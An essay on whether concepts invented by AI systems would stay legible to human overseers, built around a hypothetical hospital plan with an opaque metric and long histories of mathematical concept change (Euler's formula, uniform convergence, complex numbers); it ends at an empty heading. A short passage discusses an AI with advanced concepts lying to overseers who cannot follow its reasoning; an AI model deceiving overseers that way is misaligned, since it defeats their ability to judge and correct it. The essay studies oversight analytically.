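# Would concepts invented by AI stay legible to the humans overseeing it?

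## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human oversight of AI depends on people being able to follow what AI systems propose and do. So far the systems have mostly expressed their work in ideas that people already had. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, and *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes mathematicians reacting with a mixture of optimism, anxiety and disorientation. Systems that can settle such problems may also form ideas that no person has had, and rely on them in work that people are supposed to judge.

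Suppose that a health service asks an AI system to plan how its hospitals will share intensive-care beds through the winter. The four-page plan reads well, but its central rule is that managers must keep each hospital's "slack-coupling" below 0.4. The system coined this term while working on the problem. An appendix gives a formula for it that combines about sixty measurements, and shows that over five past winters, hospitals that stayed below 0.4 transferred fewer patients in emergencies. The official who must sign the plan can compute the number for any hospital, but she cannot say what it measures or whether it would still measure the same thing in a winter with a new virus.

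If she signs anyway, she probably hasn't overseen anything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people can play in AI decisions, holds that someone who must click "approve" every time does not become an overseer by clicking without genuine judgement. Whether she could do better depends on what kind of thing slack-coupling is and how much work it would take her to understand it.

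### Concepts, ontologies and oversight

A *concept* here is a way of grouping or describing things that changes which inferences or moves are easy to make. One example is the puzzle of whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Trying out layouts doesn't settle the question, because each failure rules out only that layout. The problem takes seconds once somebody thinks of the colours. A domino always covers one dark square and one light one, but the missing corners share a colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so dominoes can't cover the board. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives this example and defines a concept as anything that "reshapes a search landscape", meaning all the paths a problem-solver might try.

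In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) call a concept "a unit of knowledge" and test for one by checking whether another agent can learn it and use it to solve problems. That agent can be a machine. If it had to be human, nothing that humans could not learn would count as a concept, and the definition would settle the question in advance.

An *explicit concept* has a name or definition that people can pass on, as "prime number" has. An *implicit concept* guides a system's choices although nobody has stated it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has many implicit concepts. Its network steers the search towards promising lines by giving every legal move a probability, but nobody has spelled out what makes a line promising. Slack-coupling is explicit because it has a formula. People can have a formula without understanding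 it, though, and whatever led the system to pick those sixty measurements may well be implicit.

An *ontology* is the set of concepts a person or system uses to describe the world. Everyday human ontology includes chairs and dogs, while a physicist's equations may refer only to particles and fields. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes a change in what someone believes exists from a change in the ontology itself. For example, someone can learn that there is a dog called Fido without changing their ontology, but giving up the category of dogs would change it. The essay warns that a system could learn to accept human correction and later stop using the category "human being".

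Something is *legible* if a competent human can follow it in the time available for oversight. A contract clause that a lawyer can work through before Friday's signing is legible to the firm that hired her, but it would not be if she needed until spring. Legibility therefore comes in degrees, as Carter (2026) also stresses in *The Legibility Problem*, and it depends on the deadline as well as the reader.

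*Oversight* means people judging what an AI system does, and correcting or stopping it based on that judgement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a patient.

Mathematics supplies unusually clean evidence on this question because a machine can check whether a proof is correct. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program that takes a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every statement in it is an axiom or follows from earlier statements. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) presents this condition as David Hilbert's definition of a proof. A proof assistant does not test whether a human reader could state the proof's idea.

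### What "following" a machine can mean

The official with the bed plan might want any of four things when she asks to follow it:

- to check that a result is correct;
- to predict what the system will do;
- to restate its concept in terms she already knows;
- to understand why the concept works.

These do not always occur together, and the experiment by Schut and colleagues happens to show each way they can differ. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

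Being able to check a move doesn't mean being able to predict it. Anyone with a strong chess engine can confirm that AlphaZero's move in a given puzzle is good, yet one of the grandmasters matched none of its moves in the opening round. Predicting moves also doesn't require restating the concept behind them. The researchers trained a second network on example positions, without giving it a description of the concept, until it chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions.

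A person can also restate a concept without understanding it. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle, read through its calculations, and described the plan in ordinary chess language, saying that White is a pawn down but has compensation, and Black has no counterplay. On a later puzzle from the same concept, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that seemed to keep Black's extra material. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the concept. The player's description was sound, but the player presumably lacked a sense of why space on the board could outweigh material, and so of where else the idea would hold. This player could restate but not predict, so the four do not form a sequence in which each includes the ones before it.

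Mathematicians tend to prize understanding why a result is true. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) takes as his motto William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. An overseer may be able to work with less understanding than that.

### Length, hidden internals and deception

Several other obstacles can leave an overseer just as lost as an illegible concept would, and they call for different remedies.

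A proof can be too long for any person to check. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, they reduced the problem to 1,482 configurations, which took over a thousand hours of computer time to check. Mathematicians knew what each check was for, but nobody could go through them all. Such proofs have since grown longer. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that the proof is a Lean archive of 17 million lines.

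Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes a measure that helps distinguish proofs that are merely long from proofs that lack a concept. It is the size of a proof relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, so anything already in the library adds nothing to the size. A proof that is still enormous on this measure may simply be long, or it may repeat a pattern hundreds of times because its machine author never made the underlying concept explicit in a definition. The bed plan has the opposite problem, since it is only four pages long but contains one opaque word.

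Understanding how a network works internally is also a separate problem from understanding its concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers have complete access to a neural network but still do not understand how it does what it does. They know all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), can repeat any computation exactly and can intervene at any point, yet much of their work goes into finding which features of the computation matter. But a researcher could locate a concept inside a network and make no sense of it, and a system could also state a baffling concept openly in its output, as the bed-planning system did. Carter likewise distinguishes seeing inside the models from understanding what comes out of them.

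Deception is a separate problem from illegible concepts, since a system can mislead in plain English and an honest one might still bewilder its overseers. But illegible concepts can make deception harder to detect. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares a system with very advanced concepts to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and tries to explain how they work. Such a system, the essay adds, would find it easy to lie, and people who cannot follow the true explanation would have trouble noticing a false one.

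### Concepts that machines have and people lack

Schut and colleagues, and later Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, picture the concepts humans have and the concepts machines have as two overlapping circles, H and M. People and machines can communicate using the concepts in the overlap. H minus M contains the human concepts that machines lack. The question of oversight is about M minus H, the machine concepts that humans lack.

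AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol likely drew on a concept that humans lack. The move astonished commentators, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it came from a general pattern in the position that people had not thought of and have yet to understand.

People learn, so a concept can move from M minus H into the overlap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concept* only for concepts that no translation could effectively convey. The overlap may also be smaller than it looks. Hewitt and colleagues expect that inspection would show that a network's version of "sentiment" differs from the human notion, although researchers readily equate the two.

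### The drift argument and the argument from history

The fear that AI concepts will outrun human oversight can be put as an argument with three premises, the *drift argument*:

1. Capable systems will rely on concepts that humans lack.
2. Nothing in how people build these systems keeps those concepts within human reach at a tolerable cost.
3. People cannot oversee what they cannot follow.

If all three are true, human oversight will fail over a growing share of what AI systems do as the systems become more capable.

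Hewitt and colleagues support premise 1 by arguing that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap between M and H, since people do not yet know how to do what those machines can do. They are answering a view they call automatic convergence, which holds that because the overlap has grown quickly as models improved, larger models should close the rest of the gap. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that there may be no better way to classify dogs and tables than the human one, but considers alien concepts very likely in physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing old concepts with more useful ones. The words "rely on" matter in premise 1 because a strange concept that made no difference to a system's choices would give its overseers little trouble.

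Premise 2 is that a restraint is missing. Nobody designs the concepts in a neural network; Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that such networks "aren't built; they're grown". Carter adds that AI scientists will have no intrinsic reason to work within existing human categories. Asvin G. gives a more specific reason, tracing the style of human mathematics to human weakness. People hold only a handful of items in working memory and calculate slowly, so they put great effort into concepts that shorten their searches. A machine that calculates easily has less need to do this. It can use longer searches and fewer concepts of a size that suits people, who may find the resulting arguments inscrutable.

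Both research and law support premise 3. Gaube and colleagues hold that an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise when action is needed and has enough control to take it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer, including "epistemic access", which means knowing enough to recognise and mitigate risks. The European Commission's *Article 14* text of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "properly understand" its capacities and limitations, "correctly interpret" its output, and override or stop it. How much oversight would be lost under premise 3 depends on what "follow" means in it. A good deal of oversight could survive concepts that nobody understands if an overseer needs only to check results, but much less could if she must know why a concept works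 before she can tell where it will fail.

One counterargument is that past conceptual revolutions all became comprehensible in time, so those that machines begin will too. Germ theory, evolution by natural selection and quantum mechanics each required concepts that earlier thinkers did not have, and students now learn all three. Asvin G. describes how one concept became familiar. Leonhard Euler had to discover that the number of bridges meeting at each piece of land determines whether a walker can cross every bridge in a town exactly once. Students of graph theory now use that number, called the degree of a vertex, without having to think about it.

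Some writers make hopeful claims that go beyond the historical record. Litt (2026) argues in *A beginning for mathematics* that human understanding can deepen even as producing mathematics comes to depend on it less, provided that academic institutions change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formulate a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a broad class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. In a weaker form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, offer no argument that it is true, and invite others to prove or refute it.

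Carter finds the same revolutions less reassuring, because they unfolded over generations and AI could compress such changes into years or months. The argument from history doesn't depend on how long people take to understand a new concept, whereas premise 2 is about the effort understanding it requires. Both could therefore hold for slack-coupling. Students might find it elementary in fifty years, but the official has to decide before the winter.

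## How mathematical definitions were revised under pressure

The argument from history rests on episodes in which people came to share a concept that their predecessors lacked. Few of those episodes are documented well enough to show why the concept changed at each step. One that is began with a one-line formula, which led mathematicians to argue for much of the nineteenth century over the meaning of the word "polyhedron". In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) presented the dispute as a conversation between a teacher and pupils in an imaginary classroom. The pupils take positions held by real mathematicians, whom Lakatos names in the footnotes.

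### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron, as most people first meet the word, is a solid with flat faces and straight edges, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in the numbers of its corners, or vertices (V), its edges (E) and its faces (F):

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square pyramid gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

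Euler needed new concepts even to write this down. Lakatos notes that Euler coined a term for the edge of a solid, because the existing Latin word meant the side of a flat polygon. René Descartes had nearly found the formula more than a century earlier. He knew that the faces of a polyhedron have 2F + 2V − 4 corners between them, and that this number is twice the number of edges. Setting 2E equal to 2F + 2V − 4 gives Euler's formula, but Descartes was thinking in terms of angles and never combined the two facts.

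Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof in 1811. In Lakatos's classroom it has three steps:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and its surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. Only a face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays at 1. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
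3. Take the triangles away one by one. Sometimes a face and one edge disappear, and sometimes a face, two edges and a vertex. Neither changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original polyhedron had 2.

One pupil finds a fault in the third step. If he removes a triangle from the middle of the network, a face disappears but no edge or vertex does. Lakatos calls this a *local* counterexample, since it refutes a step of the proof while the cube still obeys the formula. The teacher first repairs the step by removing only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth triangle takes away two edges and no vertex, and leaves two triangles that no longer touch. So the teacher has to say that some suitable order exists, which is much less obvious than the original step.

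Many nineteenth-century mathematicians had no such worries. One of them, Ernest de Jonquières, wrote in 1890 that all indecision should have disappeared in 1811.

### Solids that broke the formula

By then mathematicians had known for decades of solids for which the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is not 2. Lakatos calls these *global* counterexamples because they refute the formula itself.

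| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube and the frame in 1812–13. He got the idea for the hollow cube from a friend's mineral collection, which included crystals enclosed in larger, translucent ones. The small stellated dodecahedron, a spiky solid that Johannes Kepler drew in 1619, has twelve faces shaped like five-pointed stars that pass through one another. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that it does not fit Euler's formula.

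The count for the frame is 0 only if it has diagonal joints at its corners, as real picture frames do, which divide the front and back into four faces each. Dimen (2025), a mathematics blogger, gets the same 16 − 32 + 16 for a prism with a hole through it. Without the joints, the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, and the count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the solid seems to satisfy Euler's formula even though it still has a hole.

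### Ways of answering a counterexample

Hardly any mathematicians gave up the formula because of the hollow cube. Lakatos sorts the other responses by what they change.

*Monster-barring* changes the definition of a polyhedron to exclude a counterexample. A pupil called Delta excludes the hollow cube by insisting that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so Lhuilier's example is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. The joined tetrahedra are a single surface, so Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge, a clause that August Möbius introduced in 1865. De Jonquières excluded the frame by requiring that through any point in space there be some plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. No such plane exists for a point in the frame's tunnel. Each clause excludes its counterexample, but only someone who had already seen that counterexample would think of adding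 the clause. Another pupil mockingly suggests defining a polyhedron as whatever satisfies V − E + F = 2, which would make the formula true by definition and therefore uninformative.

*Exception-barring* keeps the definition and narrows the claim. The claim now covers all polyhedra "without cavities or tunnels" or, more cautiously, all convex ones, meaning those with no dents. But a list of exceptions may be incomplete. Lhuilier and his editor believed that theirs covered everything, and twenty years later Friedrich Hessel found the joined tetrahedra. Restricting the claim to convex solids excludes too many solids that satisfy the formula. If one face of a cube is pushed inwards to form four triangles meeting at a point, the solid is no longer convex, but the formula still holds, since 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

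*Monster-adjustment* keeps the formula and the solid but describes the solid differently. Poinsot took the solid's faces to be twelve stars, but the triangular spikes that stick out can be counted instead. This gives sixty triangles, 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Poinsot himself later accepted this view, and in 1858 he declared the formula true of every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones, without mentioning that he had once shown otherwise. Both descriptions are legitimate, so choosing the one that fits the formula proves little.

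Lakatos prefers *lemma-incorporation*, which means finding the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks and making it a condition of the theorem. The frame breaks Cauchy's first step, because nobody can stretch it flat after cutting out one face. The theorem should therefore cover only "simple" polyhedra, which do stretch flat. The small cube standing on a larger one is simple but still gives 3. It breaks the second step, because the top of the larger cube is now a ring around the smaller one, and a line drawn from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge adds an edge without dividing the face. The class therefore also requires that any diagonal divide a face in two, and calls such faces "simply connected". The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for all simple polyhedra with simply connected faces.

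This theorem covers the dented cube again. More importantly for anyone who has to follow the change, each condition now has a reason in the proof, unlike De Jonquières's condition about a plane. A newcomer who asks why faces must be simply connected can try the second step on a ring-shaped face and see it fail.

### Who changed the meaning of "polyhedron"?

Late in the dialogue a pupil called Pi argues that the formula's critics had widened the meaning of "polyhedron", rather than its defenders narrowing it. Euler's contemporaries were not thinking of picture frames, and the formula was true of the solids they were thinking of. The critics widened the concept with the help of definitions such as Adrien-Marie Legendre's, a solid bounded by plane faces, which covered far more than Legendre had intended. Pi calls this *concept-stretching*. On this view Delta was faithfully describing the concept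 he had inherited, even though he kept changing his definition.

Pi does not conclude that the critics cheated. If everyone had kept to the old meaning of "polyhedron", Cauchy's proof would have looked perfect, and nobody would have learned which features of a solid it depends on. But the "refutation" became one only when people agreed to use the word in a wider sense, and it did not show that Euler had miscounted anything.

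The proof then widened the concept further, because nothing in the rubber version requires flat faces or straight edges. Cauchy, who pictured a rigid surface, did not notice this. August Crelle saw in the 1820s that the faces could bend, and by the 1860s several mathematicians had allowed curved edges as well. A globe with a political map therefore qualifies, with countries as faces and borders as edges, as long as no country is ring-shaped. (Italy, which surrounds San Marino, spoils the count just as the stacked cubes do.) Lakatos calls "simple object with simply connected faces" a *proof-generated concept*, because its definition consists of the conditions the proof turned out to require. It excludes some things that look like polyhedra and includes others that nobody would have called polyhedra. Lakatos, through Pi, says that it replaces the old concept rather than merely sharpening it.

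### A number that belongs to the shape

The counterexamples also followed a pattern. Lhuilier found that a polyhedron with G holes through it satisfies V − E + F = 2 − 2G (the form given on a San José State University teaching page). One hole gives 0, which is correct for the frame. But Johann Listing objected in 1861 that a solid with branching tunnels may have no definite number of holes.

In the 1890s Henri Poincaré replaced the count of holes with quantities that apply to shapes of any dimension. CWoo (2013), in *Poincaré formula*, states the result as an alternating sum:

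χ = R₀ − R₁ + R₂ − …

Here χ, the *Euler characteristic*, is V − E + F for a surface, and the R's are *Betti numbers*. For a closed surface, R₀ counts the separate pieces, R₁ counts the independent loops that do not enclose any patch of the surface, and R₂ counts the regions that the surface seals off. A sphere has one piece, no such loops and one sealed region, which gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The frame is shaped like a ring doughnut, whose surface has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, so 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, which gives 2 − 0 + 2 = 4. The star solid's twelve faces, joined edge to edge, form a surface with four holes if we ignore the places where the faces pass through one another. Each hole adds two independent loops, so 1 − 8 + 1 = −6.

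The number no longer depends on how anyone divides the surface into faces, provided each face is a plain patch without a hole. Redrawing the borders on the globe changes V, E and F, but V − E + F stays at 2. The regularity Euler had found among solids had become a property of the underlying shape. For Poincaré, a polyhedron was a space of any number of dimensions cut into cells, a very different notion from Euler's.

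Newcomers can now learn Poincaré's concept in more than one way. The usual definition of Betti numbers uses homology groups, algebra that takes students some time to learn. *On The Topology of Polygonal Meshes* (Bærentzen, 2025) instead introduces Betti numbers through the Euler–Poincaré formula and counts taken from a mesh, the network of polygons that represents a surface in a computer.

### The concept missing from a proof about sums

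A second case comes from the study of infinite sums, where the missing concept was already implicit in the original proof. In his 1821 textbook, Cauchy stated that if infinitely many continuous functions (roughly, functions whose graphs have no jumps) add up to a definite value at every point, their sum is also continuous.

Niels Henrik Abel replied in 1826 that the theorem "suffers exceptions". His example was

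sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term in the series is a smooth wave, but the sum jumps at x = π. Between −π and π the sum is x/2, so at x = 3.1 it is 1.55. At π, which is about 3.14, every term is zero and so is the sum. At x = 3.2 the sum is about −1.54.

Cauchy divided the sum s(x) into its first n terms, sₙ(x), and the remainder, rₙ(x). He argued, roughly, that a small step in x changes sₙ only slightly, because the first n terms are continuous, and that the remainder is small once n is large. He concluded that a small step changes the whole sum only slightly. The flaw is in the claim about the remainder. At any one point the remainder does become small, but the number of terms needed may differ from point to point. As x approaches π, that number grows without limit, so no single n works for all the points near π.

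The missing condition is *uniform convergence*. Ordinary convergence requires that for every point x and every margin of error ε, there is some n beyond which the remainder at x stays below ε. Uniform convergence requires one n that works for all the points together. With that condition the proof goes through. For a small step h,

|s(x + h) − s(x)| ≤ |sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)| + |rₙ(x + h)| + |rₙ(x)|

and each part on the right can be made smaller than ε/3, the remainders by choosing n and then the first part by choosing h.

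Abel had practised exception-barring, which meant restricting the theorem to power series, a family of sums for which it holds. Philipp Ludwig von Seidel found this condition in 1847 by asking which step of the failed proof the exceptions broke. Lakatos credits him with discovering the method of turning a faulty step into a new concept, as Corfield (2009) recounts in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*. Seidel's discovery came twenty-one years after Abel's example, even though experts already had a short proof and a short counterexample to work from.

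### The dispute over what Cauchy meant

Historians still disagree about what Cauchy meant by convergence. In modern accounts he made a mistake that others corrected, but he may have been using the term in a different sense.

*A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) reports that Cauchy published nothing on the theorem for decades after Abel's objection. In 1853 he returned with a modified statement, mentioned an example like Abel's without naming Abel, and explained why it did not contradict the new version. The new statement required the series to converge "always". According to *Cauchy's continuum* (2011), the meaning of this word becomes clear only in the proof, where Cauchy tests the condition at x = 1/n, a point that moves as n grows. Abel's series fails this test. If x is replaced by π − x, which puts the jump at zero, the terms after the nth still add up to about 0.62 at x = 1/n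 however large n is, so the remainder does not vanish there.

Many historians conclude that Cauchy had now added uniform convergence. The rival reading depends on *infinitesimals*, quantities smaller than every ordinary positive number but not zero, which Cauchy used freely. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) distinguishes the ordinary number line from a richer one that also contains infinitesimals. Abel took the theorem to require convergence only on the ordinary line, where his example refutes it. On the richer line, a series must also converge at points infinitely close to the jump, and Abel's does not. If Cauchy had that line in mind in 1821, his theorem may have been true all along. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports, however, that Abraham Robinson, who made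 infinitesimals rigorous in the 1960s, took the 1821 version to cover only ordinary points, and so to be false as stated.

*Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) calls the modern reading of Cauchy untenable because today's definition uses two variables, the point and the number of terms, where Cauchy had only one. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness found one of Cauchy's remarks "difficult to interpret" in terms of the modern kinds of convergence. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) attributes this difficulty to the modern terms, since Cauchy never reasoned in the pattern "for every margin there is an n such that for every x". These papers favour infinitesimals, but the evidence is mixed. For instance, Cauchy does not call 1/n an infinitesimal, although his own definition would have allowed it.

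Specialists cannot agree on which concept Cauchy was using, even though he was a leading mathematician who wrote out his theorem and proof for students, in a language still in use. They have no trouble with the theorem itself, because Seidel's explicit concept works whatever Cauchy had in mind. People can evidently replace somebody's implicit concept with a sound one without ever recovering the original.

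### Objections to taking these cases as a guide

Lakatos describes his classroom dialogue as "rationally reconstructed", and in one footnote he admits that a claim of Pi's is historically false. His pupils hear every objection as soon as somebody makes it, but real mathematicians often didn't. Kepler's star solids were forgotten until Poinsot rediscovered them. Crelle's textbook proved the formula for all polyhedra some fourteen years after Lhuilier had published the frame, Poinsot seems not to have known of the frame in 1858, and de Jonquières was still barring it in 1890. The counts and the logic of the repairs still hold, and any reader can check them, but the dialogue makes the repairs seem faster than they were. Steps that are easy to follow in hindsight took the people involved most of a century. This matters for premise 2 of the drift argument, which is about how much effort understanding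 takes at the time.

A different complaint is that few concepts grew this way. The logician Solomon Feferman gave the natural numbers as an example of a concept that was clear throughout, without a series of rival definitions. De Benedetto (2023), in *Lakatosian and Euclidean populations*, accepts such cases and treats Lakatos's pattern as one end of a scale. He considers all the versions of a concept together with the problems that mathematicians want it to solve. In a "Lakatosian" population, many versions compete over the same problem, and similar versions are about equally useful. The model case is polyhedra, for which Lakatos's book has at least thirteen definitions, all addressing Euler's formula. At the other end, a "Euclidean" population has few versions and little competition, and a small change in the definition can make a large difference to its usefulness.

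The scale seems a fair correction, and later readers can still hope to follow the other cases. A concept that hardly changes, like natural number, leaves them little to catch up on. Axiomatic concepts can change more abruptly. William Rowan Hamilton spent years looking for numbers that would do for space what complex numbers do for the plane, and in 1843 he found quaternions by giving up the rule that xy = yx. No counterexample to a theorem forced this change, but it can be stated in one line, and anybody can see which rule was dropped. The harder cases may be those where mathematicians choose a definition for reasons of organisation or convenience. Corfield mentions discussions of how best to generalise the idea of a smooth space, and he thinks "proofs and refutations" would misdescribe them. The record of those discussions consists of arguments about which definition works better, and no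 single case decides between them.

The last objection is that modern mathematics has put an end to such revisions. In the 1940s Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, introduced the term *open texture* for the way a concept can meet a case that its rules of use never provided for. If a creature looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether it is one. Waismann thought that mathematical definitions were exempt. The picture frame suggests they aren't, and the philosopher Stewart Shapiro has used Lakatos to argue that informal mathematical concepts have open texture too. Defenders of the exemption can answer that the trouble came from loose definitions, and that if a polyhedron is defined in formal axioms, every object either satisfies the definition or doesn't.

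Lakatos's pupils also have this argument. When one of them defines "stretching" exactly, as a continuous one-to-one mapping with a continuous inverse, a sceptic proposes to stretch the word "stretching". Another pupil suggests a truce that keeps the logical terms fixed so that rational discussion remains possible. This seems partly right, because no new solid can overturn a proved theorem inside a fixed formal theory, but the axioms do not determine whether the definition was worth having. Corfield objects that Lakatos never explained how concepts change once a theory is formal, and offers a passage from the mathematician Yuri Manin as an explanation. In Manin's account, mathematicians improve their intuition as they work out what a new definition implies, then find the definition too narrow and start again.

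A proof assistant would not end that cycle either. It could check a theorem about any of the thirteen kinds of polyhedron once somebody had formally defined that kind, but the result would not show why anyone should prefer one kind to another.

### Why outsiders could follow the revisions

Lhuilier and de Jonquières disagreed about whether the frame was a polyhedron. They had no reason to disagree that it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, or about what happens when someone removes a face and tries to flatten the rest. Likewise, anyone who adds up Abel's series will find that it jumps at π. Even without a shared concept, the parties had a proof and a counterexample that both could inspect, so a third person could follow each revision. Disputes over words such as "harm" or "consent" have no comparable object that everyone can check.

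The history of a definition's revisions is easy to lose. Lakatos complains that some textbooks print Möbius's definition of a polyhedron without mentioning the solids it was meant to exclude. He also found that the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* needed 45 lines to define an ordinary polyhedron. Someone who reads those 45 lines without knowing their history is in much the same position as the official with slack-coupling and its sixty measurements. Both can apply the definition to any case, but neither knows what each clause is for. It would help the official to have a record of which earlier version of the measure failed, in which winter, and which step of the system's reasoning the new version repairs.

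## What made past conceptual revolutions comprehensible

When sixteenth-century Italian algebraists came across the square root of −121, they couldn't relate it to anything they could inspect, as they could relate whole numbers to objects they counted. Mathematicians took more than two centuries to find something that made this possible. Students now learn complex numbers routinely, so this case supports the argument from history. Other concepts stayed obscure for decades, and at least one is still obscure. Comparing these cases gives some idea of what a reader needs to understand a new concept.

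### Complex numbers

In 1545 Girolamo Cardano published a formula for cubic equations. For x³ = px + q it gives

x = ∛(q/2 + √D) + ∛(q/2 − √D), where D = (q/2)² − (p/3)³

Rafael Bombelli, an engineer, applied it to x³ = 15x + 4 in his *Algebra* of 1572, and D came to 4 − 125 = −121. When a negative number turned up under the root in a quadratic, people concluded that the equation had no solution. Bombelli couldn't, because 4 plainly is a solution: 4³ = 64 = 60 + 4. So he calculated with √−1, now written i, as if it were a number whose square is −1, and found that

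(2 + i)³ = 8 + 12i + 6i² + i³ = 2 + 11i

Since √−121 is 11i, the two cube roots in the formula are 2 + i and 2 − i, and they add up to 4.

This gave people a reason to trust the rules, but they still didn't know what i was. Two centuries later, Euler calculated fluently with such numbers but still called them impossible. In 1797, the surveyor Caspar Wessel showed how to picture them. He placed a + bi at the point a units across and b units up, and multiplied two points by multiplying their distances from zero and adding their angles. Multiplying by i is then a quarter turn, and two quarter turns take 1 to −1. Finding Bombelli's cube root means dividing an angle by three, since 2 + 11i lies at about 79.7° and its cube root, 2 + i, lies at about 26.6°.

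Wessel wrote in Danish, and hardly anyone noticed his paper for a century. Jean-Robert Argand published the same geometric picture of complex numbers in Paris in 1806, and Carl Friedrich Gauss endorsed it in 1831.

### Galois theory

Abel proved in the 1820s that no formula like Cardano's solves every equation of degree five. But some of these equations do have solutions built from roots, and Évariste Galois wanted to know which. In manuscripts of about 1830, he attached to each equation a *group*, which consists of the shuffles of its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation with rational coefficients between them. For example, the solutions of x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 are √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Exchanging √2 and −√2 preserves these relations, but √2 and √3 cannot change places, because one squares to 2 and the other to 3. Only four of the 24 possible shuffles meet this condition. Galois showed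 that an equation has a solution built from roots exactly when its group can be broken down in stages of a certain simple kind, each corresponding to the extraction of a root.

In July 1831, Siméon Denis Poisson reported to the Paris Academy that he had tried hard to follow Galois's proof but could not judge it. He also objected that nobody could apply Galois's criterion by looking at an equation's coefficients. Galois died after a duel the next year, aged twenty.

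Joseph Liouville published Galois's papers in 1846, and Enrico Betti filled in many of the missing arguments in 1852. In 1870 Camille Jordan's treatise on substitutions made groups a subject in their own right, with examples from geometry as well as algebra. Students who learn about groups first can reach Galois's criterion in a few steps, and can then derive the older results from it. General formulas exist for equations of degree two, three and four because the shuffles of their solutions break down as the criterion requires. The 120 shuffles of five solutions do not break down this way, so there is no such formula for degree five.

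### Infinitesimals

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published his calculus in 1684. To find the slope of the curve y = x², he let x grow by an infinitely small amount dx and took the ratio

((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = 2x + dx

He then dropped the dx, leaving 2x. George Berkeley objected in 1734 that dx has to be non-zero when we divide by it and zero when we drop it. He mocked such vanishing increments as "the ghosts of departed quantities", but he did not dispute the answers. Students had been learning the method from the Marquis de l'Hôpital's textbook since 1696, and for well over a century people taught, used and checked a concept that nobody could properly justify.

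The epsilon-delta definition, which Karl Weierstrass was teaching in Berlin by the 1860s, removed infinitely small quantities. The slope is L if for every margin ε there is a δ such that the ratio lies within ε of L for every non-zero step h smaller than δ. For x² the ratio is 2x + h, which differs from 2x by h, so δ = ε works and no term has to be dropped.

In the 1960s, Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous by using a theorem of logic to construct a larger number system that contains them and obeys the same elementary laws as the ordinary one. Dropping dx became legitimate because it now meant rounding to the nearest ordinary number. H. Jerome Keisler wrote a first-year calculus textbook based on this system in 1976.

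### Grassmann and the Italian geometers

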